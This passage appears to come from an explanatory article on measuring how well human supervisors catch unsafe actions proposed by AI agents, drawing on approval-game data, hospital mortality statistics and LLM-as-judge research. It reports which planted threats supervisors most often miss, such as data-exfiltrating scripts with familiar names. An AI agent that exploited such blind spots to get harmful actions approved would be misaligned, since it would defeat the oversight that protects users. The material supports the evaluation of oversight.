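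Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that many people approve actions without much thought. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. These results are self-reported and don't measure how many unsafe actions got through, but they suggest that careful code review is poor evidence that a team reads permission prompts carefully.

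### Why another test found a catch rate of two thirds

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) uses data from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats, a catch rate about five times Anthropic's.

The players knew that they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Anthropic's testers had no such warning and saw one planted command each. People who expect danger in a third of prompts will read more carefully than people who have just approved fifty harmless ones, so the game probably overstates the catch rate in ordinary work. Even so, players seemed to miss a larger share of threats towards the end of a game, though Wauters notes that the clock running out could explain this.

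The game also shows that a supervisor can raise the catch rate by stopping more commands, including safe ones. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. In 45% of cases, players blocked a routine command that clears out old build files. Someone who refuses every request has a catch rate and a false-stop rate of 100%, so $c$ means little without $f$. Anthropic did not report how often its testers refused harmless commands.

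The catch rate depends on the people, the actions and how often danger comes up, so neither 13.6% nor two thirds applies generally. Each deployment needs its own estimate, and there are three main ways to get one.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test places known unsafe items among real ones, as Anthropic did. The catch rate is the number caught divided by the number planted. The company can also estimate the false-stop rate by counting how many acceptable actions the supervisors stop. For this, it can plant known acceptable actions or have experts confirm that a sample of ordinary requests is acceptable.

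This method assumes that the planted actions are as hard to spot as the real ones. Wauters's figures show how much depends on the choice:

| Planted action | Share that players caught |
|---|---|
| Blatant destruction, such as deleting everything on the disk | 88% |
| Lasting changes to settings, such as a hidden scheduled task | 76% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 67% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 65% |
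| A familiar script name that hides an instruction to send data out | 35% |

The last row is a single command, and the game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt, but most players evidently did not read them. The game had three disguised scripts, and players caught 47.5% of them overall. A company could therefore report a catch rate of 88% if it planted only blatant commands, or less than 50% with the same supervisors if it planted only disguised scripts. A fair test would plant unsafe actions in the same proportions as the agent really proposes them, but nobody knows those proportions in advance. Past incidents are a reasonable guide, although they overrepresent the failures that somebody noticed.

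A seeded test also assumes that planting actions does not change how supervisors behave. If planted actions are too frequent, supervisors will start looking for them, and the measured catch rate will be higher than usual. Rare planting avoids this but takes longer to give a usable figure, because a precise estimate needs many planted actions. If supervisors catch 40 of 50, for example, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. And if supervisors learn to recognise planted actions by their style, the test will measure how well they spot planted actions rather than real problems.

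### Expert audits

Auditors can instead take random samples of the actions that supervisors allowed and those they stopped, and have experts decide which were unsafe. The sample of stopped actions shows how many stops were justified, and the sample of allowed actions shows how many unsafe actions the supervisors missed. Scaling both up to the full log gives $c$, $f$ and $u$. The German researchers used a similar method when they had doctors read thousands of patient records to check the sepsis codes. Sampling has a big advantage over a seeded test because it uses the agent's real actions.

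Unsafe actions that get past supervisors are rare, which makes the catch rate hard to estimate from a small audit. In the earlier example, deployment A's supervisors stopped 258 of 10,000 actions, 160 of them unsafe. Of the 9,742 actions they allowed, 40 were unsafe, so the true catch rate was 80%. An audit of 500 allowed actions would find two unsafe ones on average. About 13% of the time it would find none, and the catch rate would be estimated at 100%. About 15% of the time it would find four or more, and the estimate would be 67% or less. Auditors can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily from risky types of action, such as deletions and payments, and then weighting the results to match the full log.

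An audit also assumes that the experts are right, and even a small error rate matters when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose the experts wrongly label as unsafe 1% of the acceptable actions that A's supervisors allowed. That would add about 97 false misses to the 40 real ones, and the estimated catch rate would drop from 80% to about 54%.

Experts may also disagree about what counts as unsafe. The most divisive command in Wauters's game displayed a settings file from the user's home folder, and 46% of players approved it. Some developers keep passwords in that file, so the command can leak secrets on some computers and not others. An auditor who doesn't know the setup has to guess. Hindsight can also mislead auditors, because an action that turned out badly looks more obviously unsafe afterwards than it did to the supervisor. Auditors should therefore see what the supervisor saw, plus any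 facts needed to judge the risk, but not the outcome or the supervisor's decision.

### Two independent reviewers

A third method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then makes a second catch and checks what share is marked. For an agent, two reviewers separately list the unsafe actions they find in the same log. The supervisors can serve as one of the reviewers.

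Suppose one reviewer finds $n_1$ unsafe actions, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists. If the reviewers' findings are independent, the second reviewer should find the same share of the first reviewer's list as of all $N$ unsafe actions. So $m/n_1$ is roughly $n_2/N$, which gives:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The first reviewer's catch rate is then $n_1/N$, which equals $m/n_2$. The method doesn't require planted actions or an infallible expert to identify what both reviewers missed.

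It does need the two reviewers to miss different things, and in practice people tend to find the same obvious problems and miss the same subtle ones. Anthropic's experiment allows a check, because the true number of dangerous commands is known. Treat the testers as one reviewer and the checker as the other. Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the checker allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

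| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Capture–recapture would estimate 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands, which is only 7% below the true 1,053. But it would estimate that the testers and the checker both missed 35 commands, when they both missed 110. It would also put the checker's catch rate at 96% instead of 89%. These errors arise because testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. In a real log, nobody would know the true total, so the estimate would look reasonable.

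False stops cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Suppose a second set of supervisors, as good as A's, reviews the same 10,000 actions independently. Each set correctly stops 160 of the 200 unsafe actions, with 128 in common, and the formula gives 200. But if each set's 98 false stops are also counted, each set has 258 stops, with about 129 in common, and the estimate rises to 516. An expert therefore has to remove the false stops before anyone applies the formula. The removed stops can then help estimate $f$.

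### Correcting the intervention rate

Once a company has estimates of $c$ and $f$, it can work backwards from the intervention rate to the unsafe-action rate. The identity $r = uc + (1-u)f$ can be written as $r = f + u(c-f)$, and solving for $u$ gives:

$$u = \frac{r-f}{c-f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Positive tests include both real cases and false alarms, just as supervisors' interventions include both justified and mistaken stops. For deployment A, with $r$ = 2.58%, $c$ = 80% and $f$ = 1%, the formula gives 1.58/79, or 2%, which is correct.

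When the catch rate is low, a small change in the false-stop rate $f$ can greatly change the formula's result. For example, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts ($r$), and the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment was 13.6% ($c$). If $f$ is 2%, the unsafe-action rate is 1/11.6, or 8.6%. If $f$ is 2.9%, it is 0.1/10.7, or 0.9%, about a ninth as high.

These inputs are illustrative, and neither result is an estimate for Claude Code. The 3% comes from ordinary users and the 13.6% from paid testers in a different setting, and both values of $f$ are invented. The table shows what other values would give, with $r$ at 3% throughout:

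| | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 2% | $f$ = 2.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ = 5% | 50% | 33% | 4.8% |
| $c$ = 13.6% | 16% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| $c$ = 80% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

When $f$ is close to $r$, nearly all the interventions are mistaken stops, and the few justified ones are hard to measure at any catch rate, which is why the estimates in every row fall so steeply between the second and third columns. Dividing by $c-f$ causes a separate problem because it magnifies any error in the numerator. When $f$ is 2%, dividing by 0.116 multiplies an error in $r$ by more than eight, while dividing by 0.78 multiplies it by only 1.3. If supervisors stopped unsafe and acceptable actions equally often, $c-f$ would be zero, and the intervention rate would be the same however dangerous the agent was. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists better-than-random judgement as an assumption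 of the estimator.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If $f$ were 3.5%, $u$ would be negative, so the three inputs could not all be right for the same deployment. The intervention rate is therefore a useful upper limit on the false-stop rate, as long as supervisors do better than chance.

### What research on AI judges adds

Developers increasingly use one AI model to grade another's answers, and researchers have recently applied the Rogan–Gladen estimator to these AI judges. A judge that marks some wrong answers correct and some correct answers wrong misstates a model's accuracy in the same way that an imperfect supervisor misstates an agent's unsafe-action rate.

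Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. In the terms used here, the standard error of $u$ is approximately:

$$\frac{1}{c-f}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{(1-u)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{u^2c(1-c)}{m_1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions used to calculate the intervention rate $r$, $m_0$ is the number of known acceptable actions used to estimate $f$, and $m_1$ is the number of known unsafe actions used to estimate $c$. Suppose $r$ = 3% comes from 10,000 actions, $f$ = 2% from 1,000 acceptable actions and $c$ = 13.6% from 1,053 unsafe ones. The estimate of 8.6% then has a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 16%. If $c$ were 80%, the estimate would be 1.3%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 2.5%.

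In the case with the low catch rate, about four fifths of the variance comes from $f$, so planting additional dangerous commands would hardly narrow the interval. Checking 10,000 acceptable actions instead of 1,000 would narrow it to about 5–13%. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, such as ten examples of each type, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining checks.

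Comparing two deployments is harder because $c$ and $f$ can differ between them, and using one set of measurements for both can give a badly wrong answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but an AI judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' marks with the same error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points lower, with a confidence interval (19 to 49 points lower) that excluded the true difference.

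It failed because the judge was much better at marking one model than the other. The difference $c-f$, called Youden's index, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points lower to 53 points higher, was too wide to be useful. In the illustration with $c$ = 13.6% and $f$ = 2%, the index is 0.12, not much better than the judge's 0.09 for Gemma's answers.

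The same mistake would reverse the comparison between deployments A and B. B's agent proposes twice as many unsafe actions as A's, but its intervention rate is only 1.36%. Correcting that rate with A's catch rate of 80% would give 0.36/79, or about 0.5%, and make B's agent look four times safer than A's. This is another reason not to rely on a catch rate that a supplier measured at a different customer. Fiedler recommends estimating the index separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval.

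Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't require estimating $c$ and $f$. It corrects the intervention rate by the average error found in a random audit. Suppose supervisors stopped 3% of all actions, and that in an audit of 1,000 actions they had stopped 32 while experts judged 50 to be unsafe. The supervisors stopped 1.8 percentage points too few, so the estimate of $u$ is 3% plus 1.8 percentage points, or 4.8%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

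Prediction-powered inference requires the audited actions to be a random sample from the same deployment. Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the checked examples differ from the rest, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator can remain valid as long as the error rates stay the same. Planted commands are deliberately unlike the ordinary mix of actions, so the Rogan–Gladen estimator should be used for results from a seeded test. A company that can randomly audit each deployment would usually do better with prediction-powered inference.

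A refined version of prediction-powered inference also sets how much weight the intervention rate gets. Fiedler shows that this weight approaches zero as $c-f$ does, and the estimate becomes the share of audited actions that the experts judged unsafe. If supervisors catch very little, a buyer who has the audit learns almost nothing more about the agent from the intervention rate.

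## Adjusting for differences in the tasks

Two companies with equally careful supervisors can report very different intervention rates because one company's agent files receipts and the other's pays suppliers. Statisticians have two main ways to adjust for this. Direct standardisation calculates what each deployment's rate would be if they all did the same mix of work. Indirect standardisation compares a deployment's interventions with the number expected for the work it did. The standardised mortality ratio (SMR), which the press has long used to rank hospitals, is an indirect measure and is poorly suited to ranking.

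### Giving every deployment the same mix

To standardise directly, sort the actions into categories and calculate each deployment's intervention rate in each category. Then choose a standard mix of work, in which category $k$ has a share $w_k$ and the shares add up to 1. If $r_{ik}$ is deployment $i$'s rate in category $k$, then:

$$\text{directly standardised rate}_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{ik}$$

Take two new deployments, X and Y, whose agents each propose 10,000 actions:

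| | Deployment X | Deployment Y |
|---|---|---|
| Routine actions | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Interventions in routine actions | 90 (1%) | 24 (0.8%) |
| Consequential actions | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Interventions in consequential actions | 100 (10%) | 560 (8%) |
| Crude rate | 1.9% | 5.84% |
| Standardised rate, half routine and half consequential | 5.5% | 4.4% |

Y has a lower rate than X for both types of action, but its crude rate is three times X's because 70% of its actions are consequential, compared with 10% of X's. Weighting both types equally gives Y the lower rate. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

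Y has the lower rate in both categories, so it would have the lower overall rate with any standard mix. In other comparisons, the choice of mix often decides the result. If Y's rate for routine actions were 2% instead of 0.8%, Y would still have the lower overall rate with the half-and-half mix (5% against 5.5%), but X would have the lower rate with 90% routine work (1.9% against 2.6%). The change happens when routine work makes up two thirds of the mix. A buyer should therefore use the mix of work it plans to give the agent, which it can do only if suppliers publish a rate for each category.

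Direct standardisation needs a reliable rate in every category, and the number of categories multiplies with each characteristic included. Five types of task, three levels of complexity, two of reversibility, four of permissions and three of user experience make 360 combinations. With 10,000 actions, each combination would have about 28 on average, and at a typical rate of 2% most would have one intervention or none.

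Some combinations will have no actions at all, which can reverse a comparison. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example with two hospitals. The first has death rates of 20% for children, 10% for adults and 20% for elderly patients. The second admits no children, and its rates for adults and elderly patients are a fifth higher, at 12% and 24%. If the standard mix is 25% children, 50% adults and 25% elderly, the first hospital's standardised rate is 15%. The second hospital's is 12%, because nothing is added for children, so the worse hospital looks better. Rescaling the second hospital's remaining weights to add up to 1 gives 16%. This restores the right order but understates the gap, because adults, who have the lowest death rate, now get two thirds of the weight in the second hospital's rate but half in the first's.

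### Why two ratios cannot be ranked

Indirect standardisation avoids the problem of small categories by borrowing rates from a large reference group, such as all the deployments in an industry. If $n_{ik}$ is the number of actions deployment $i$ has in category $k$, and $R_k$ is the reference rate for that category, then:

$$\text{ratio}_i = \frac{\text{observed}}{\text{expected}} = \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}\, r_{ik}}{\sum_k n_{ik}\, R_k}$$

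The numerator is the deployment's total number of interventions, so it doesn't matter if a category has only five actions. The drawback is that the weights come from each deployment's own mix of work. Suppose the reference rates are 1% for routine actions and 5% for consequential ones, and two deployments each have rates of 2% for routine actions and 5% for consequential ones.

| Per 1,000 actions | 90% routine | 10% routine |
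|---|---|---|
| Observed interventions | 18 + 5 = 23 | 2 + 45 = 47 |
| Expected interventions | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1 + 45 = 46 |
| Ratio | 1.64 | 1.02 |

The two deployments have the same intervention rate for each type of action, but one appears to have 64% too many interventions and the other looks almost normal. This is because both have twice the usual rate for routine work, but only the first does much of it. The ratio is just as unreliable for tracking one deployment over time. If the first deployment moved from mostly routine to mostly consequential work, its ratio would fall from 1.64 to 1.02 without any improvement.

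Two ratios are comparable if the deployments have the same mix of work, or if each deployment's rates are a constant multiple of the reference rates, for example 20% higher in every category. Otherwise the comparison has an error of unknown size. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* (Evans, Seaton and Manktelow, 2013) quotes an old warning that such comparisons may avoid being grossly misleading only "thanks to the mercy of Providence".

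They also measured the error, using records of 7,243 very premature babies in 11 British neonatal units. They modelled the risk of death in one unit and applied that model to the babies in another, so that both units had the same death rate for the same kind of baby. The ratio of the two units' SMRs should then have been 1. It was between 0.92 and 1.00 among the three units that provide the full range of medical care, but as high as 1.68 between units that provide different levels of care. The largest errors came from the model for a unit with only 11 deaths, so they may be exaggerated.

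Comparing these ratios is less misleading when the hospitals are larger and resemble one another. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) begins with an invented example in which two hospitals give identical care but have ratios of 136 and 61, where 100 is the expected level. It then recalculates the ratios of 61 real Dutch hospitals, which ranged from 68 to 132, as if each hospital had the average share of urgent admissions. No ratio changed by more than 5.5%, and the same hospitals remained significantly better or worse than expected.

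The results were less stable when Pouw and colleagues gave every hospital the average mix of patients with other illnesses. Eight hospitals changed category, although most of their ratios moved by only a few points. One hospital's ratio rose from 95 to 123, which dropped it from 23rd place to 57th. The analysis changed only one of the nine factors at a time, so differences in several at once could have a larger effect.

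The Dutch hospitals' share of urgent admissions ranged from 38% to 76%. Agent deployments can differ far more than that, since one agent may only read documents while another only issues refunds. The small errors among Dutch hospitals are therefore only weak evidence that rankings of agents would be accurate. Pouw and colleagues suggest comparing ratios only within groups of similar hospitals, and the same precaution would help with agents.

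A single ratio still shows whether a deployment has more or fewer interventions than the reference group would have on the same work. That may be enough for an insurer reviewing one customer, but a buyer choosing between two agents needs the direct method.

### Grouping by risk

Nicholl and colleagues propose a way to keep the direct method when there are too many categories. They group cases by how risky they are instead of by every combination of characteristics. For agents, it would work like this:

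1. Pool the logs from all the deployments and fit a model that predicts the chance of an intervention from the features of each task.
2. Sort all the tasks by predicted chance and divide them into about ten bands, each with roughly the same number of interventions.
3. Calculate each deployment's actual intervention rate in each band.
4. Average those rates, weighting each band by its share of all the tasks.

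Bands with equal numbers of tasks would be simpler, but when interventions are rare, the lowest bands might contain no interventions. Ten bands seem to be enough. In data on about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, using ten bands ranked the hospitals in nearly the same order as using 25 (a correlation of 0.998).

The same data show why the older direct method works poorly. The model had more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics, and every hospital lacked patients in some of them. Even with rescaled weights, two of the eight hospitals ranked worst by the older method were not among the worst 40 under the new one.

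The new method's results were very close to the hospitals' SMRs. Nicholl and colleagues note that these hospitals had similar patients, and that the two methods should diverge as differences in case mix grow, though they did not measure by how much. They also think the choice of risk model probably matters more than the choice of standardisation method. That applies even more strongly to agents, because the model would be fitted to interventions and so would reflect the supervisors' habits as well as the tasks' risks. The catch rate needs a separate correction.

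### What remains after adjustment

When a model adjusts for case mix, it can account only for factors that somebody has identified and measured accurately, so the effects of all the others remain in the result. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, use the term "case-mix adjustment fallacy" for treating any difference that remains after adjustment as a difference in quality.

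Adjustment changes which hospitals stand out. Würdemann, Elfrink and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance*, compared deaths within 30 days of admission among 39,374 hip fracture patients at 64 Dutch hospitals. Before adjustment, nine hospitals had significantly more deaths than expected. After adjustment, eight did, but only three of them were among the original nine. The adjusted list is probably fairer, since the share of patients aged 80 or over ranged from 26% to 72% across hospitals. But the change also shows how much a hospital's position depends on which factors the model includes, and a different set might have produced a third list.

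Lilford and Pronovost argue that even with a good model, the differences left after adjustment would be mostly noise. They cite research in which 0.25% of hospital admissions ended in an avoidable death. If about 5% of patients die in hospital, only one death in twenty is avoidable. A hospital with twice the usual number of avoidable deaths would then have only about 5% more deaths in total. British hospitals' SMRs vary by about 60%, and a hospital would need thirteen times the usual number of avoidable deaths to have 60% more deaths in total, so quality of care is unlikely to explain most of the variation. Intervention rates have a similar weakness, since many interventions have little to do with danger.

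Researchers can test adjustment methods by comparing their results with those of randomised trials. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four adjustment strategies this way and found that none adequately removed the bias from comparisons of non-randomised groups. In some cases the unadjusted results were closer to the truth than the adjusted ones. Hospitals usually can't assign patients at random, but a company testing two agents can easily assign tasks to them at random, which makes adjustment much less necessary.

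Yet an unexplained difference can be a reason to investigate. Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, describe Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust with a published ratio of 127 for 2005/06. The trust set up a group to look into the ratio, and the group spent much of its effort on whether poor record-keeping was to blame. The national regulator, which had given the trust fairly good ratings based largely on self-assessment, then investigated and found poor care that had led to unnecessary deaths. The later public inquiry, which Imperial College London quotes, concluded that blaming poor coding of records "offers little reassurance".

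Lilford and Pronovost argue that investigators might have found faults as serious as Mid Staffordshire's at other hospitals if they had looked as hard. If so, the case shows that a high ratio can lead investigators to a real problem, but not that hospitals with high ratios have more problems than the rest. A company with an unusually high adjusted intervention rate should look at what its supervisors are stopping, and a company with a low rate has as much reason to check what its supervisors are missing.

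### When the same label means different things

Adjustment can also make a comparison worse when a risk factor means different things in different places but the model treats it as the same everywhere, an error known as the constant risk fallacy. Lilford and Pronovost give the example of diabetes being more dangerous in Glasgow than in Four Oaks, near Birmingham. A model that uses the average effect of diabetes will predict too few deaths among diabetic patients in Glasgow and too many in Four Oaks, which makes Glasgow's hospitals look worse than they are.

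*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways this can happen. One is that hospitals record similar patients differently. In the paper's example, two identical hospitals each treat 7,000 patients, of whom 1,500 die. The patients are spread evenly over seven levels of other illness, with a risk of death that rises from 2% to 57%. One hospital records the levels correctly, so its expected deaths are 1,500 and its ratio is 100. The other often records too low a level, so its expected deaths fall to 743 and its ratio rises to 202. The crude death counts correctly show the hospitals as equal, and the adjustment introduces the false difference.

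The adjustment can also mislead when the records are accurate. Emergency patients are usually sicker than planned admissions, so the model predicts more deaths among them. But some hospitals admit people with minor injuries as emergencies, while others treat them and send them home. Admitting them lowers a hospital's ratio of actual to predicted deaths, because the model overestimates their risk.

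Mohammed and colleagues looked for both problems at four hospitals in the English Midlands with published ratios from 88 to 143. They tested whether each risk factor had the same relationship with death at each hospital as in the national model from the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London. They found no difference for sex or deprivation and only a slight one for age. But emergency admission raised the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the model allowed for, depending on the hospital and year.

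The hospitals' admission practices differed. Between 10.4% and 20.4% of emergency patients went home or died on the day they arrived, and these patients died at less than half the rate of those who stayed longer. The hospital with the highest SMR had the smallest share of same-day patients in all three years, and the one with the lowest SMR had the largest share in two of them.

The effect of the index of other illnesses also varied between hospitals, apparently in part because of differences in coding depth, the number of diagnosis codes staff record per admission. The hospital with the lowest SMR recorded the most codes and had the highest illness scores, but its patients did not look sicker by other measures, such as length of stay or the crude death rate. As all four hospitals recorded more codes, the differences in the index's effect shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

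These findings fit the constant risk fallacy, but they don't rule out differences in care. Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that a risk factor could have a stronger effect at one hospital because that hospital treats the affected patients worse, and that no statistical method can separate the two explanations. The 355% figure came from Mid Staffordshire in 2006/07. The regulator's investigation focused on emergency admissions there and found poor care, so part of that excess may reflect the poor care the ratio was meant to detect.

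Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, defended the method, which their own unit had developed. They accepted that coding errors affect the ratios but said the size of the effect is what matters, and they called the example with a ratio of 202 extreme and artificial. They had also recalculated the ratios without adjusting for other illnesses. If leaving out a factor barely changes a ratio, errors in recording that factor can't have distorted the ratio much.

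Later evidence partly supports them. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that leaving out other illnesses changed the ratio by more than 5 points at only 16% of hospital trusts. The German sepsis study described earlier also found that errors in coding other illnesses mattered much less than errors in identifying the sepsis patients. But Jarman, Aylin and Bottle, in *Hospital standardized mortality ratios*, found that modest changes in the ratio could move a significant minority of hospitals across the limits used to identify unusual results. According to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*, the unit's own graph showed that hospitals recording about 2.5 codes per patient had ratios 15 to 20 points higher than those recording nearly 6, though with a lot of scatter.

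Neither side was fully independent, because the company that published the ratios was the Dr Foster Unit's main funder and the regional health authority had commissioned the study by Mohammed and colleagues. Errors in coding other illnesses probably don't explain most of the differences between English hospitals, but they can badly mislead anyone judging a particular hospital. The 16% figure also doesn't cover emergency admission, which had the largest discrepancies.

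Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, investigate why the ratio of a hospital trust in Shropshire rose from 99 to 118 in a year. They plotted observed and expected deaths separately and found that observed deaths had stayed about the same while expected deaths had fallen. Most of the change was at one of the trust's two hospitals, where staff had begun to record fewer codes per patient. The patients' age and length of stay did not suggest that they had become healthier. A company that publishes an adjusted intervention ratio should also publish its observed and expected interventions, so that readers can see which changed.

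### Which differences to adjust for

Würdemann and colleagues include in the case mix only characteristics that the hospital's care cannot influence. Bottle and colleagues explain the problem with adjusting for a second operation, which is often riskier than a first. If surgeons had to operate again because the first operation went badly, expecting more deaths among these patients would excuse the hospital for its own mistake. Bottle and colleagues would also leave out billing categories, which reflect the treatment a hospital chose and any complications that followed.

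By the same reasoning, whether to adjust for an agent's supervisors and permissions depends on what someone is comparing. A buyer who will supply its own supervisors and permissions wants to compare the agents themselves, so it should adjust for both. An insurer covers the whole deployment, including any decision to give the agent wide permissions and inexperienced supervisors, so it should not adjust for either.

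| Variable | Comparing agents | Comparing whole deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Domain, such as coding or customer service | Adjust | Adjust |
| Complexity of the request | Adjust | Adjust |
| Whether the task requires something irreversible | Adjust | Adjust |
| Permissions | Adjust, unless the product dictates them | Don't adjust |
| Users' experience | Adjust, with care | Don't adjust |
| Steps taken, running time, errors and retries | Don't adjust | Don't adjust |

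Task complexity has to be measured from the request, because the agent's behavior affects almost everything recorded afterwards. Suppose two agents fix the same fault, one in ten steps and the other in sixty after several mistakes. If complexity is measured by the number of steps, the second agent's task appears harder, and the adjustment discounts the extra interventions that agent needed.

Reversibility is harder to adjust for because the agent often chooses between a reversible action and an irreversible one. Suppose two agents each clear out 1,000 old customer records. One archives 900 and deletes 100, while the other deletes all 1,000. Supervisors stop 1% of archiving actions and 10% of deletions, whichever agent proposes them. The crude intervention rates are 1.9% and 10%. Adjusting for the type of action makes the two agents look identical, which hides the second agent's main fault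 of deleting records it could have archived.

The comparison of X and Y has the same weakness, because it is fair only if Y's tasks required 7,000 consequential actions. If Y's agent took many of them unnecessarily, the standardised rate of 4.4% makes Y look better than it should. Sorting by what the task required, instead of what the agent did, avoids this problem, but someone then has to judge what each task required.

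A buyer comparing agents should also adjust for permissions that a customer chose to grant, such as letting an agent send payments. But if a product works only with full access to the company's accounts, that access is part of the product, and the buyer should count any extra interventions against the product.

Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners, so a difference in users' experience could easily distort a comparison. But adjusting for experience can also mislead, because the product can influence it. A frustrating product may drive people away before they gain much experience, and adjusting for its shortage of experienced users would then hide one effect of its faults. Randomly assigning users to agents avoids this problem, as long as the trial also counts the users who give up.

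Even a suitable variable can mean different things at different companies. Mohammed and colleagues suggest asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to another hospital. Age would not change, but the number of recorded illnesses might. For an agent, the amount of a payment would be the same in any company's log, but a label such as "high risk" might not be. "Deletes data" falls in between. A program can detect deletion reliably, but the deletion could mean clearing temporary files at one company and erasing customer accounts at another. Including the number of records affected and whether a backup exists would make the comparison fairer.

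Hospital researchers have also moved from labels to measurements. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* describes a model based on routine blood tests and vital signs. One hospital might record an unconscious patient as a stroke and another might record the same patient as a faint, but the patient's blood results should be similar at both.

Since no set of variables is certain to be right, an analyst should try several sets. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates* recommends this after finding that few studies had recalculated death rates with different methods. If deployment Y has the lower intervention rate under every reasonable adjustment, the result is fairly secure. If the ranking depends on whether the adjustment includes users' experience, the report should say so.

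### When a model rates the difficulty

Few companies record how difficult each task is, so the obvious solution is to have a language model rate difficulty from the logs. For its study of agent use, Anthropic relied on its own model to rate complexity. This method is inexpensive and applies the same instructions everywhere, but the ratings can still be wrong by different amounts in different deployments.

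If the model reads the whole log, it may rate a task as hard because the agent struggled with it. The rating then depends partly on the agent's performance, as the number of steps does. Showing the model only the request and the files that existed at the start prevents this. The model should also not see which agent did the work or whether anyone intervened.

The remaining way to estimate a task's difficulty is from the wording of the request. One company's staff may write a page of instructions, while another's write "fix the login page" for the same job. If the model rates short requests as easy, the second company's work will look easier than it is, much as a hospital's patients look healthier when it records too few of their diagnoses.

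Suppose two deployments each do 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and humans intervene in 2% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, so each deployment has 120 interventions. The model labels the difficulty of the first deployment's tasks correctly but labels half of the second deployment's hard tasks as easy.

| | Correct ratings | Half the hard tasks rated easy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks rated easy | 1,000 | 1,500 |
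| Interventions in tasks rated easy | 20 (2%) | 70 (4.7%) |
| Tasks rated hard | 1,000 | 500 |
| Interventions in tasks rated hard | 100 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Expected interventions at 2% and 10% | 120 | 80 |
| Observed divided by expected | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Directly standardised rate, half easy and half hard | 6.0% | 7.3% |

The deployments are identical, so their equal crude rates of 6% are accurate. Both direct and indirect adjustment make the second deployment look worse. The direct method produces a smaller error than the indirect method, but it cannot remove the error because the tasks are in the wrong categories.

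In the table, hard tasks also have five times the intervention rate of easy ones in the first deployment but only about twice the rate in the second, which is a clue that something is wrong. Mohammed and colleagues tested for this kind of discrepancy. Bad ratings cause it in this example, but the same pattern could appear if the second agent really were worse at easy tasks. To tell these explanations apart, people who know the work could rate a random sample of tasks from each deployment without seeing the model's ratings. The error rates of the model's ratings need to be estimated separately for each deployment, as catch rates do.

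Changing the rating model can have the same effect over time. If a newer model rates more tasks as easy, expected interventions will fall and the ratio will rise, as happened in Shropshire when staff recorded fewer codes. Re-rating all the old tasks with the new model keeps the series consistent.

### Deployments with no tasks in common

Adjustment compares how two deployments handle similar tasks, so it only works if they have some similar tasks. Suppose one company's agent only schedules meetings and has an intervention rate of 1%, while another's only pays invoices and has a rate of 6%. The second agent might be worse, or paying invoices might need more supervision, and the two logs don't contain enough information to tell which.

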